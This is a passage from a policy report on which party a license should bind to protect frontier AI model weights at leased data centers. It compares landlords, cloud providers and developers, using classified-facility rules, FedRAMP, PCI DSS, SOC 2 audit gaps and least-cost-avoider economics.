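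An ordinary landlord isn't a contractor under these rules, so it doesn't need a clearance as long as it has no access to classified information. Its obligations come from the lease. The tenant needs the landlord's permission to strengthen the walls, close off vents and install alarms, and the landlord has to accept that its own cleaners and electricians can't enter the room freely. If the landlord refuses, the tenant can't do classified work there.

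The Secure Federal LEASEs Act, passed at the end of 2020, requires landlords who lease high-security space to the federal government to disclose their owners. Landlords and their property managers also need the government's approval to enter the space. Congress passed the Act after its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2017 that federal agencies were leasing high-security space in 20 foreign-owned buildings, some of it for classified operations. The owners included companies based in China, and most of the agencies the auditor asked had not known their landlord was foreign. The Act does not cover a contractor's own lease, but an AI developer could ask its landlord for the same two terms.

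When a second intelligence agency wants to use a secure room that another has already approved, the two generally have to sign an agreement before the second agency moves in. The second agency accepts the existing approval and pays for any extra protection it wants. For contractors on military bases, the base is both their landlord and part of the government that checks them. The Department of the Air Force has a manual on how to oversee these contractors where it has formally kept that job for itself.

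The government also expects a plan for keeping a cleared company apart from its foreign parent if the two work in the same building or very close together. Anthropic is in a somewhat similar position as a rival's tenant at Colossus 2. No government appears to require such a plan for commercial AI, though the companies' contracts might.

The classified system has clear advantages for protecting model weights. The company that holds a secret must protect it wherever it is, so leasing the building doesn't excuse weak physical security. The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach to developers. The classified rules go further when the host itself handles the secret, because a cloud provider running a classified system would be a contractor and would need its own clearance. A developer's promise under the Code doesn't bind its cloud provider.

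Classified-work rules depend on the government owning the secrets. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) lists nine executive orders among the sources of its authority. A president can decide who may see government documents, and a contractor that breaks the rules can lose its clearance and its business. Model weights belong to private companies that mostly sell to private customers, so applying equally strict rules to them would probably require a new law, unless the government was the customer.

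Classified-work rules also take time to meet. Clearing a company and its staff can take many months, so a neocloud that adds a site every few months would struggle to keep up. Large cloud providers already serve intelligence agencies, but they do it in separate data centers with cleared staff. A developer that wanted this level of protection would have to give up much of the flexibility that makes renting attractive.

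Even then, copies can get out without leaving a record. Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee at the National Security Agency, had a clearance and worked inside a secure site. He copied a huge number of classified files before he left in 2013. Investigators spent months trying to establish what he had taken, and officials said they might never know for certain.

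## Should a license bind the facility owner, the cloud provider or the developer?

A license for AI data centers could go to the company that owns or runs the facility, to the cloud provider, or to the developer. Lawmakers could also make one company answer for the whole site, or license each company for its own layer. They could borrow from the nuclear and grid rules, which put duties on owners and operators, or from the classified-work rules, which put them on whoever holds the secret.

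Few published proposals aim mainly to prevent the theft of model weights. Bills about electricity and pollution tend to bind the facility owner, and bills about dangerous models tend to bind the developer. Proposals that bind cloud providers would mostly require them to monitor their customers. Most of these proposals leave out at least one company whose security failures could allow such a theft.

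### Licensing the facility

A large data center can't move, draws hundreds of megawatts, needs permits and shows up in satellite images, so a regulator could find it without the owner's help. A license for the facility would stay with the building when tenants changed. It could also give inspectors a legal right to enter, which a developer usually has to negotiate through someone else's lease.

In 2023, Microsoft wanted the government to license powerful AI models and also the data centers that train and run them, according to Fortune (2023). Under Microsoft's blueprint, AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, would run only on "licensed AI infrastructure". The infrastructure's operator, which could be a cloud company or a utility with its own machines, would hold the license. It would have to build in a second layer of protection so that people could step in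 if the application's own safeguards failed. Microsoft's aim was to keep control of AI systems, but a regulator could add security conditions to the same license. Microsoft already ran such infrastructure, so it would probably have found the license easier to get than a new neocloud would.

The US government briefly tried registration. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report the existence and location of very large computing clusters. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the threshold as 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision then common for training. The order applied to companies that owned or were developing a cluster, so at Abilene it would probably have bound Oracle, not the venture that owns the buildings. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

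The closest measure now before Congress is an environmental bill, H.R. 9183 (S. 4727 in the Senate). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains that operators of AI data centers above 50 megawatts would have to report their environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The threshold applies to a facility or a connected group, so an operator couldn't avoid it by dividing a site into small buildings. If a report was six months late, the agency could impose a penalty based on the size of the site and the length of the delay. The bill contains no security duties, but a security law could define an AI site as this bill does, by its power use, regardless of which models run there.

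A landlord doesn't control most of what a remote thief needs, so licensing only the facility isn't enough. Crusoe can't update the management controllers on Oracle's servers in Abilene, and CoreWeave's landlord may not know whose machines are in its halls. One answer is to limit the landlord's license to doors, guards and records, and to forbid the landlord from renting space to an unlicensed cloud provider. That would help against physical theft, but someone else would still have to be responsible for securing the servers.

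### When the owner is a shell company

A license based on ownership could bind a company that exists only to hold assets, like the Apollo vehicle that holds Anthropic's TPUs. Such a company can't check badges or investigate a break-in itself, so it would have to hire someone to do it.

It may also have little to lose. A company that can't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. The Apollo vehicle has $800 million of equity and $34.5 billion of debt, so if its assets lost a little over 2 percent of their value, its equity would be gone on paper. Lenders with a claim on the chips would normally be paid before a regulator collected a fine.

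Finally, the regulator may not know who really owns the company. Since March 2025 the US Treasury has exempted American companies from the federal rule that required them to report their real owners, so a licensing agency would have to ask for this information itself.

The Commerce Department's November 2026 export rule already makes data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries check whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A security license would need the same check on facility owners, because a hostile owner could do more damage to a tenant than a hostile customer could.

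These problems are a good reason to license the company that runs the building and to treat a purely financial owner much as the NRC treats a passive co-owner of a reactor. The owner would have to disclose who controls it and get permission to sell, while the operator would do the security work.

### Licensing the cloud provider

Heim and colleagues make the most detailed argument for putting duties on companies that supply computing, which they call compute providers. They want these duties to add to the rules on developers and not to replace them. A provider would have four roles:

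| Role | What the provider would do | How feasible it looked in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the site, hardware and network, and help protect customers' models | Good enough against opportunistic attackers if the customer does its part, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keep basic information on customers and how much computing they use | Highly feasible, since providers already collect it for billing |
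| Verifier | Confirm who a customer is, tell training from serving, and estimate the computing used | Probably feasible, but checking the code or training data would mean seeing it |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for a single model |

Suppose a law required developers to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A customer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second. The provider can multiply these numbers to get a ceiling of about 3.9 × 10^26 operations. The customer will probably use well under half of that, because chips rarely run at full speed, but the provider has a reason to ask whether the customer notified the government. If the customer can't show that it did, the provider could report the customer or hold back the chips.

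A developer might try to hide a training run by splitting it among several providers. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be difficult if the threshold were just above the size of current models. A new generation typically uses about ten times as much computing, so the developer would need more than ten providers to stay under the limit at each. Few companies can supply computing on that scale.

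The argument for making providers responsible for security is simpler. One provider serves many developers, so a better lock or a faster firmware update protects all of them. Heim and colleagues compare this responsibility with existing rules for data centers that handle health or defense data. They suggest that a government could enforce security requirements through registration, as it does with banks, or by making them a condition of buying AI chips. They also see a possible role for licensing providers, as some countries do with operators of critical infrastructure. They do not offer a full plan, and describe their paper as a conceptual model for debate.

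Heim and colleagues' definition of a provider would cause problems in a leased building. It focuses on companies that both own and operate data centers, but at Abilene the owner and the operator are different companies. A law that used this definition unchanged could miss the landlord, much as the cloud providers' shared-responsibility pages do. The definition works better for developers that run their own sites, because it includes companies that supply computing only to themselves.

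Two of the four roles can also conflict, because confidential computing that keeps the provider from reading a developer's weights also keeps it from checking what the machine is doing. Heim and colleagues hope that developers will be able to use the same hardware to prove specific facts, such as that they ran a required safety test, while keeping everything else private. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use. Until it works, providers would have to rely on billing records, power use and network traffic.

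Some cloud providers also have reasons to supervise developers poorly. If the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, both gain from fast progress and might agree on a false report. Heim and colleagues cite Google, which builds data centers for its own products, and the ties between Anthropic and Amazon. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly limits on such partnerships.

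A host that competes with its customer creates the opposite problem. SpaceX wouldn't help Anthropic hide anything, but it would benefit from knowing when Anthropic was training a new model and how much computing the training took. A duty to record this information would give SpaceX a legal reason to collect it. The power to cut off customers would be even more useful to a competitor, so a law would have to let only the regulator order a cutoff, except perhaps in an emergency.

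Lawmakers have already used parts of this approach. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made operators of computing clusters identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. It also set rules for developers, so it would have bound two of the three companies. The Commerce Department's new rule covers remote access to chips abroad. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, says the aim is to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries. CyberScoop reports that companies will also need licenses to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The data centers will have duties concerning who their customers are, but reports of the rule don't mention protecting those customers' weights.

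The main argument against licensing only the provider is that the provider can't prevent the developer's mistakes. A provider would have had no good way to stop the OpenAI models that escaped through a flaw in OpenAI's own proxy, or to recognize a download made with a stolen but valid password. Heim and colleagues accept this and say the provider's protection could fail unless the developer also has good security.

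### Licensing the developer

Most recent American proposals bind developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive outlined five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarizes them as follows:

- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
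- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period would limit how soon a much more capable model could help to build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

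All five apply to companies that develop frontier models, and none places a duty on a landlord or a cloud provider as such. *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026), describes the powers to block training as close to a license to train. Such powers would give a regulator a strong way to demand good security, since it could block training before there were any weights to steal.

Amodei treats the security of weights mainly as part of competition with China. Besides domestic regulation, he wants export controls on chips, blocks on Chinese access to remote data centers, and strong protection for weights and algorithmic secrets. He also says Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve security around its weights. No landlord or cloud provider could have made that decision. But the delay was voluntary, and Amodei warns against relying on self-regulation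 because one company that defects can put the public at risk.

Anthropic's earlier proposal, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), also covers developers. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). The spending test matters because the state laws use only a revenue test, so a well-funded developer with no product yet could fall outside them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says developers should secure their whole development environment against internal and external threats. That presumably includes any rented data hall where they train models.

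In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers put advanced models through a federal testing program before release. A year later, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care and let the government block models it judged unsafe, but they had not published a text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would also override state AI laws, so if it had no security rule of its own, the state clauses on protecting unreleased weights might no longer apply. Parekh writes that Amodei wants a federal law that mostly sets a minimum and lets states go further.

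Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a law more likely. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed, and that enough Republicans were unlikely to vote to override a veto.

An advantage of licensing the developer is that one license could cover the copies of its model weights at every host. Anthropic, for example, uses many hosts. The developer also decides which hosts get a copy, holds the encryption keys and knows which model is most valuable.

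The developer doesn't control the hosts and may not have seen the landlord's lease. A regulator could approve a developer's license only if its hosts agreed to inspections. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* contains a related idea, that developers should have to know both their cloud and their customers. Hosts that want frontier customers would have a reason to agree. Small developers would have less influence over a large cloud company, but they are less likely to need the license.

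### One license for the whole site

Under a lead license, one company would answer to the regulator for everything that affects security at the site, including the work of its contractors and tenants. No prominent proposal for AI appears to include such a license. The closest precedent is joint registration on the power grid, in which one company accepts the duties of a whole group.

The attraction of having a lead is that an inspector who found an unescorted technician beside the racks could hold the lead responsible without first working out whose technician it was. The lead would also have a reason to find tasks that no company had taken on, because it would be penalized if they were left undone.

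The lead would also be responsible for people it doesn't employ. It could refuse the job unless the others gave it the right to inspect their work and remove their staff, and the need for a license would help it get these terms. But a large cloud company might not accept orders from a landlord, and a landlord might not let a tenant choose its guards. The others might also become careless if the lead pays the fines, so the lead would need a contractual right to recover them from whoever caused the problem.

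Companies could also choose a lead that has little money or experience, so the regulator would have to approve the choice. A campus with two cloud companies, like the enlarged one in Abilene, might need one lead for each group of buildings and a separate arrangement for the shared gates and power supply.

### A license for each layer

Microsoft's blueprint argues that the law should give companies different duties depending on which part of the technology they manage. It divides AI into five layers: applications, the interfaces that connect them to a model, the model, the software that speeds up training, and the data-center infrastructure. The European rules for cloud and data-center providers take a similar approach to hosts.

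Microsoft's lowest layer combines the data center with the computers in it. That suited its example, a supercomputer in Iowa that Microsoft built for OpenAI's exclusive use. For a leased site, the law would need to treat the building and the machines separately.

Licensing each company for what it controls seems fair and gives the regulator direct authority over all of them, but each company could blame the others for a breach. Suppose a technician from the cooling contractor is alone in a data hall for forty minutes, and three weeks later someone finds a probe inside a server. The facility owner says the technician was on the cloud provider's access list. The cloud provider says the owner's guard should have provided an escort. The developer says it encrypted its files, as its license required. All three statements may be true even though the model weights were readable in the server's memory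 the whole time.

Kakao and its landlord each had grounds to blame the other after the Pangyo fire. Blame would be harder to settle after a theft, which leaves much poorer evidence than a fire. The law could reduce this problem by making two companies each fully responsible for some duties. If the landlord and the cloud provider both had to ensure that visitors were escorted, neither could use the other's failure as an excuse. But each might still rely on the other to pay for the escort, and the regulator would have to penalize both often enough to discourage that.

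Separate licenses also take more work to issue. A delay in one could hold up the whole site, and a small landlord might decide a frontier tenant isn't worth the trouble.

### How the three companies compare

| Question | Facility owner or operator | Cloud provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the risk? | Doors, guards, power and cooling | Servers, management plane and most of the network | Keys, software and its own staff's access |
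| Who knows of it? | Knows who entered, but maybe not whose model is inside | Sees server faults, firmware history and some traffic | Knows where the weights are and what they are worth |
| Who can pay for a failure? | Varies; a shell company may have almost nothing | Large clouds can; indebted neoclouds may not | The largest developers can pay fines, but perhaps not for a disaster |
| Who stays when tenants change? | Usually stays, though the owner may sell | Usually stays until its lease ends | Leaves |
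| Who is within the regulator's reach? | Yes, because the building is in the country | Usually, through its equipment and staff at the site | Not always, if a foreign developer rents remotely |
| Who can least easily shift the duty? | Can hire an operator or sell to a new company | Can leave physical security to the landlord | Still needs to protect the weights wherever it moves them |

In deciding whom a license should bind, control and knowledge should count for more than the ability to pay a fine. A fine can make a company more careful, but it can't bring back a copied model. The cloud provider and the developer have more control and knowledge than the facility owner because between them they control the machine and the software on it. The cloud provider is also easier to reach and more likely to stay.

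The developer has the most reason to protect the weights, because it loses an expensive product if someone steals them. A host loses some business and perhaps pays a small capped sum. A license would therefore probably change a host's behavior more than a developer's, even though the developer knows more about what it is protecting.

### Who can prevent a theft most cheaply?

Law and economics has a well-known way to choose among several parties that could have prevented a harm. Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* proposed putting the cost on the "cheapest cost avoider" (also called the least-cost avoider), the party that could have prevented the accident, or reduced its cost, at the lowest expense. If a factory can fit a machine guard for $50 and every worker would otherwise need $500 of training to avoid the same injury, the factory should pay for injuries.

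In an example with invented numbers, a technician has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing a disk, and the theft would cause $10 billion in harm, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. The developer can cut that loss by 90 percent, or $9 million, by encrypting the disks for $1 million a year. The landlord can cut it by half, or $5 million, by hiring escorts for $2 million a year. The developer is therefore the least-cost avoider. Once it has encrypted the disks, escorts would cut the expected loss by only another $500,000 a year, so they aren't worth buying for this threat.

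Now suppose the technician attaches a probe to a running server, with the same odds and the same harm. Disk encryption doesn't help, because the weights are readable while the model runs. Escorts cost $2 million and save $5 million, so the landlord should provide them. But if the landlord's contract caps its liability at $5 million, its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year, and it won't spend $2 million to halve that.

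Probably the best argument for a developer license is that a well-funded developer could pay everyone else to be careful, which would include paying for the escorts. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs little, the parties will reach the efficient result whichever of them the law holds responsible. But if $2 billion of the harm falls on the developer and $8 billion on the public, for example because criminals use the model in cyberattacks, escorts would save the developer only $1 million a year, and it wouldn't buy them either. A developer on a neocloud would also have to bargain with the landlord through the neocloud.

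The least-cost avoider is different for different kinds of theft:

| How the thief gets the weights | Who can probably stop it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a disk from a server | Developer | Encrypts the files and keeps the key elsewhere |
| Uses a developer employee's stolen password | Developer | Limits access and watches for unusual downloads |
| Leaves altered firmware for the next customer | Cloud provider | Reinstalls the firmware between customers |
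| Takes over a cloud administrator's account | Cloud provider | Requires two people to approve access to a running server |
| Attaches a probe to a running server | Whoever controls entry to the hall | Provides escorts and locks the cabinets |

A thief will probably take whichever of these routes is least protected. Making only one company responsible would be efficient if a single precaution stopped every theft, but here it would leave the other routes open. The test therefore supports separate duties for each layer, provided that the regulator assigns them by type of theft instead of making each company responsible for "security" in its area.

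For cases in which nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi suggested choosing the party that can most easily pay the others to take precautions, which he called the best briber. In a leased building this is usually the neocloud, because it has contracts with both the landlord and the developer. That makes it the natural lead licensee for problems that aren't clearly anyone's responsibility.

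### Three sites

The right choice depends on the site. The table below applies each design to a developer in its own building, a developer that rents from a neocloud in a leased building, and a developer hosted by a rival, as Anthropic is at Colossus 1.

| Design | Own building | Neocloud in a leased building | Rival's data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility license | Works, because it binds the developer | Binds the landlord and leaves out the servers | Binds the rival, but leaves out the tenant's keys and software |
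| Cloud license | Works if the law covers computing for a company's own use | Covers the servers, and the building only through the lease | Covers the site, but makes the rival monitor its competitor |
| Developer license | Works | Binds a company that can't inspect the landlord | Binds a company that can't control its rival's staff |
| Lead license | The developer leads | The neocloud leads | No good candidate |
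| License for each layer | One company holds them all, with extra paperwork | Covers everyone, with a risk of disputes in the data hall | The rival answers for the site and the tenant for its weights |

When a developer owns the building and runs the machines, the choice between the designs matters little, and a single license is simplest. The regulator should still check that the company hasn't put the building into an empty subsidiary and that it remains responsible for outside guards and technicians.

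When a neocloud operates in a leased building, licensing one company does not cover everything. If the law can bind only one, the neocloud is the best choice, because it controls the management plane and can put security terms in its contracts with both the landlord and the developer. A better arrangement would license the neocloud as the lead for the site, license the developer for its own keys, software and staff, and bind the landlord directly for the doors and guards it runs. The neocloud's finances would also need checking, because if it failed, the regulator would lose its lead company just as lenders and landlords were deciding what to do with the machines.

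The answer changes most when the host is the developer's rival. If SpaceX were the lead at Colossus 1, it would have a legal reason to inspect how Anthropic protects Claude. If Anthropic were the lead, it would need authority over the guards and administrators of SpaceX, which also trains Grok. Neither company should have to supervise the other, so each should have its own license and report to the regulator separately. The regulator could check SpaceX's staff without showing Anthropic their files, and check Anthropic's security without revealing it to SpaceX. Separate licenses cost more than a lead license and leave the regulator to settle disputes between the companies, but neither company gets official access to the other's secrets.

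A site can also change categories. Colossus 2 was a developer's own building until SpaceX rented part of it to Anthropic, though the machines and guards may have stayed much the same. If SpaceX had obtained a license for its own model, that license would have needed new conditions before Anthropic's weights arrived.

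## How could the gaps between license holders be closed?

Even if the owner, the neocloud and the developer each held a license, gaps could still open wherever one company's work meets another's, as when the owner's technician repairs a pump between the neocloud's racks. Other industries address such gaps with written tables of duties, audit reports that companies share with their customers, and contract terms that bind suppliers further down the chain. All of these can also hide a gap, usually because each company assumes another has covered it.

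### Writing down who does what

Nscale's public responsibility matrix leaves out the services a frontier developer would most likely rent, and nobody has to approve it. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for authorizing the cloud services that agencies use, is stricter. A provider that applies has to go through a long list of security controls and mark where each one comes from. FedRAMP (2023) lists the options in its template for the High level. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to an imaginary AI data center.

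| Mark | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Service provider (three variants) | The provider performs the control with company-wide systems, with something specific to the service, or with both | Reinstalling firmware between customers |
| Configured by customer | The customer has to choose a setting | A limit on outgoing data in the developer's account |
| Provided by customer | The customer has to bring its own hardware or software | The developer's key server |
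| Shared | The provider and the customer each do part | Training staff |
| Inherited | Another cloud system that already has FedRAMP authorization performs it | Guards and door locks, if the company that runs them has authorization |

The rule on inheritance closes the most gaps. A provider can inherit a control only from a service with its own FedRAMP authorization. Otherwise the provider is fully responsible for the control, even if another company does the work. A landlord that rents out only space and power probably has no authorization, because FedRAMP is for cloud services. A cloud provider in a leased building would therefore be responsible for all 26 physical and environmental entries on the High list, from visitor records to emergency power, although the landlord's staff would do most of the work. The provider would need a lease that requires the landlord to do this work and provide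 proof of it.

FedRAMP also specifies who tests what. An independent assessor tests the provider's controls and checks that customers can inherit the ones on offer. The customer tests its own part, but the provider doesn't have to check that it does, so a shared control can end up only partly tested. For example, the provider's routers might enforce a cap on outgoing data that the developer sets. The assessor can confirm that the cap works but has no reason to object if the developer sets it as high as 200 gigabits a second.

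Customers get their own version of the table. *Release of Cloud.gov Pages Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2022) announced one for a government website-publishing service. The matrix marks each control as Cloud.gov's, the customer's or shared, and explains which ones a customer can inherit in full or in part. The service was authorized at the Moderate level, but the summary covered only the shorter list of controls for the Low level, so a customer with stricter needs had to look elsewhere for the remaining controls.

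A matrix like this goes out of date. FedRAMP's 2026 control reference marks some controls for assessment every year, but a yearly assessment is too slow for a site where a tenant can leave on 90 days' notice. A license could require the companies to revise their matrix before any change of tenant or operator.

The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, puts more emphasis on dividing duties in writing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), shops and other companies that handle card data must investigate their suppliers, sign suitable agreements with them, allocate responsibility for each requirement and check suppliers' compliance at least once a year. The rule also covers suppliers that never handle card data but could affect its security. A similar rule for model weights would cover the landlord and the cooling contractor.

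Suppliers have a matching duty to tell customers which requirements are the supplier's and which are the customer's, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's 2024 answer *What evidence is a TPSP expected to provide to customers*. The council, which writes the standard, suggests a responsibility matrix as one way to do this. But according to WithPCI, an unofficial site that reprints the standard, neither a matrix nor a compliance certificate counts as the written agreement in which a supplier acknowledges its responsibility. Cloud providers' public shared-responsibility pages wouldn't count either.

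The council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes* (2024) clarifies that suppliers have to document the split of duties only if their service meets one of the customer's requirements or may affect the security of card data. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a customer can satisfy the rule on managing suppliers even if a supplier doesn't comply with the standard. Complete paperwork therefore doesn't guarantee that the supplier is secure. For model weights, it would be better to combine the two schemes. The landlord would sign for its part, as under the card rules, and the neocloud would stay responsible for any part that no licensed company had signed for, as under FedRAMP.

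### What the auditor left out

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, and the company shows the report to its customers. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. SOC 3 is a shorter version for general readers.

A company that depends on a supplier can choose whether the audit for its SOC 2 report examines the supplier's controls (the inclusive method) or leaves them out (the carve-out method), according to a comparison table on the US Department of Labor's website (2022). Schellman, an audit firm, counts data-center hosts among the typical suppliers and suggests a carve-out when it's hard to get a supplier's full cooperation. A company that uses a carve-out must still describe the services left out and the types of controls it expects the supplier to have,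 according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs.

Recent audit reports leave out systems at different points in the supply chain. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models. The auditor didn't evaluate AWS, which hosts the platform and handles physical security and the destruction of old hardware. The auditor of the American arm of OVHcloud, a cloud provider, left out a Canadian data center that belongs to the parent group. That site houses some of the bastions, the gateway machines through which the American arm's administrators log in to its servers with full rights.

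Landlords also leave contractors out of their audit reports. The *SOC 3 for Service Organizations Report* (2025) covers DC BLOX, a colocation company with five sites in the southeastern United States, but not Weiser Security Services, whose guards patrol those sites, watch the cameras and check visitors' IDs.

A developer, a cloud provider and a landlord in the same supply chain (METR, OVHcloud and DC BLOX are not) could all get clean reports in this way. The developer's auditor would leave out the cloud, the cloud's auditor would leave out the building, and the landlord's auditor would leave out the guards. Unless the guard company had its own report, nobody would have tested whether the night guard checks IDs. Companies are supposed to check the suppliers their audits leave out, and METR reviews AWS's report every year. But a company usually reads only its own supplier's report, so the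 developer usually wouldn't see a report on the guards.

A report can also leave out a control without a carve-out. Telehouse (2026) is a Type 1 report on a landlord with sites in London. It treats seven of the standard criteria as not applicable, including those on logical access, malicious software and configuration changes, because the company sells only space, power and physical protection. Yet Telehouse's operations staff monitor the building-management systems and manage door access remotely, using computers that an intruder could attack. DC BLOX treated every security criterion as applicable. Customers who saw only that each landlord had an auditor's report would miss this difference.

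Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services* covers 18 German sites in 2023. It excludes cross-connects, through which model weights could leave, and generally excludes joint ventures, the kind of company that owns the buildings at Abilene.

Developers may have trouble getting these reports. Nebius, a neocloud, releases its SOC 2 report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Telehouse's auditor, BDO, forbids readers from bringing a claim over its report or sharing it without permission. However, Telehouse and Digital Realty both list suitably informed regulators among the permitted readers of their reports.

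A licensing agency could therefore collect all the reports for a site and require the license holders to fill in a coverage list. For each control in the license, the list would name the report that tested it and the dates the report covered. If a line were empty, someone would have to pay for a test before the weights arrive. This is probably cheaper than making every auditor use the inclusive method, because each supplier would have to be examined only once. The lead company could also commission a cybersecurity risk management examination, a different type of audit in which its managers answer for all the controls in the program, including those the landlord operates.

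Reports also arrive late. BDO signed its opinion on Telehouse in June 2026 for controls as they stood in February. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditors of cloud providers partly address this by directing auditors to check whether a provider tells its users about the risks its audits uncover, and to check a sample of repairs to see whether the provider followed through.

### Terms that reach the whole chain

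A flow-down clause requires a company to put its own duties into its contracts with suppliers. The Pentagon's standard cybersecurity clause, for example, requires contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to include the clause in subcontracts that involve such information. At an AI site, a clause like this would not cover the landlord or the cooling contractor, because they never receive the model weights. A better rule would cover any company with access to the place where the weights are or to equipment that could expose them.

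The card industry's guidance makes the main supplier responsible for managing and monitoring its own suppliers, according to WithPCI, and customers can also write terms for these "nested" suppliers into their agreements. But a clause that passes a duty down to the next supplier weakens as lawyers rewrite it. A duty to report a break-in within 24 hours might become "promptly" in the lease and disappear from the guard company's contract. Normally, only the company one link up the chain can enforce the clause, and a neocloud that can't find another building may decide not to press its landlord. The license could supply wording that companies must copy exactly, and let the developer and the regulator enforce it.

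The data-center owner could owe duties directly to the regulator instead of through a chain of contracts. It would sign a short undertaking to do things such as keep camera footage for a set period and admit inspectors. The regulator could then enforce the undertaking without proving a breach of the lease, and the owner would still be bound if the neocloud went bankrupt. Europe has a precedent in finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors can oversee technology companies that are critical to banks. The first list of these companies included the data-center landlords Equinix and Digital Realty as well as the largest clouds.

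A direct duty on the owner can conflict with the lease. CoreWeave's lease gives it access at all hours, so its landlord could be in breach if a regulator ordered it to keep someone out. The lease would need a clause that excuses the landlord for obeying the regulator. Owners might demand higher rent for agreeing to the clause, and tenants with many years left on a lease couldn't make them agree. A law could force the change, but it's easier to agree on the terms early. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) recommends that security specialists take part before a company buys land or signs a lease.

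Every contract needs to grant inspection rights, because one missing clause can keep an inspector out. The European finance law requires contracts for critical services to give the bank and its regulators unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. A license could require the same rights in every contract, from the developer's to the guard company's. Inspections also create a risk, since inspectors may see other customers' machines and learn the layout of many frontier sites. To limit this risk, they could read drawings and access logs on site without taking copies away.

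A license should also cover changes in who controls the site, because a new guard company can undo months of checks in one night. Different changes call for different rules:

| Change | Possible rule | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New facility operator or guard company | Approval before its staff enter | The old company quits suddenly, so the site needs a temporary permit |
| Sale of the building or its parent company | Approval before closing | The sale happens abroad, several companies up |
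| New lender | Notice only, with approval before the lender takes over | A court appoints a manager before the regulator can react |
| New tenant | Notice, and a test of network separation before machines change hands | The tenant sublets to a company the regulator never hears about |

The rule for lenders follows the nuclear rule. The table leaves out one change that involves no sale. A neocloud could hand control of its management controllers to a contractor working from another country while the owner, tenant and lender stayed the same. The license should therefore require approval whenever another company gains the power to restart or reinstall the servers.

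Leaving the site needs its own procedure. A workable order would be:

1. The developer moves out anything it needs and deletes the keys from its own key server.
2. The neocloud erases every drive that held weights, checkpoints or backups, and destroys any drive that it can't erase.
3. It clears the chips' memory and reinstalls the firmware on every server.
4. An outside checker takes a sample of drives and servers and looks for anything left over.
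5. The regulator receives the serial numbers and results before the next customer gets the machines.

OVHcloud publishes a deadline for purging a customer's data, which is seven days after the contract ends unless the customer has asked for 15 days to retrieve it. Publishing a deadline helps, but it doesn't prove that the data was erased on time. FedRAMP's High list includes a control for approving, tracking and verifying the erasure of storage media, which would provide that proof.

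The procedure is hardest to follow during a dispute, when a landlord may have locked the neocloud out or a lender may have sent people to collect the chips. A license could forbid anyone from holding or selling drives that contain weights, even if the neocloud owes them money. The drives could stay sealed on site until the developer or the regulator has supervised their erasure.

### A 300-megawatt site, row by row

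Suppose an owner builds a site with 300 megawatts of computing equipment. The owner runs the power and cooling itself, and hires a guard company and a cooling contractor. A neocloud leases the whole building and owns and runs the servers. The neocloud rents two-thirds of them to a developer, which keeps the weights of an unreleased model there, and the rest to another customer. If each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draws 2 kilowatts, the site has about 150,000 chips.

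Each of the three companies has a license, and the neocloud leads on anything the matrix doesn't cover. Each row of the matrix has only one accountable party, although other companies may do some of the work.

| Control | Accountable party | What others must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Owner | The guard company checks IDs and patrols | Entry logs, camera footage and results of surprise entry tests |
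| Technicians' access to the halls | Neocloud | The owner admits only people on the neocloud's list | A work order, badge record and escort's name for every visit |
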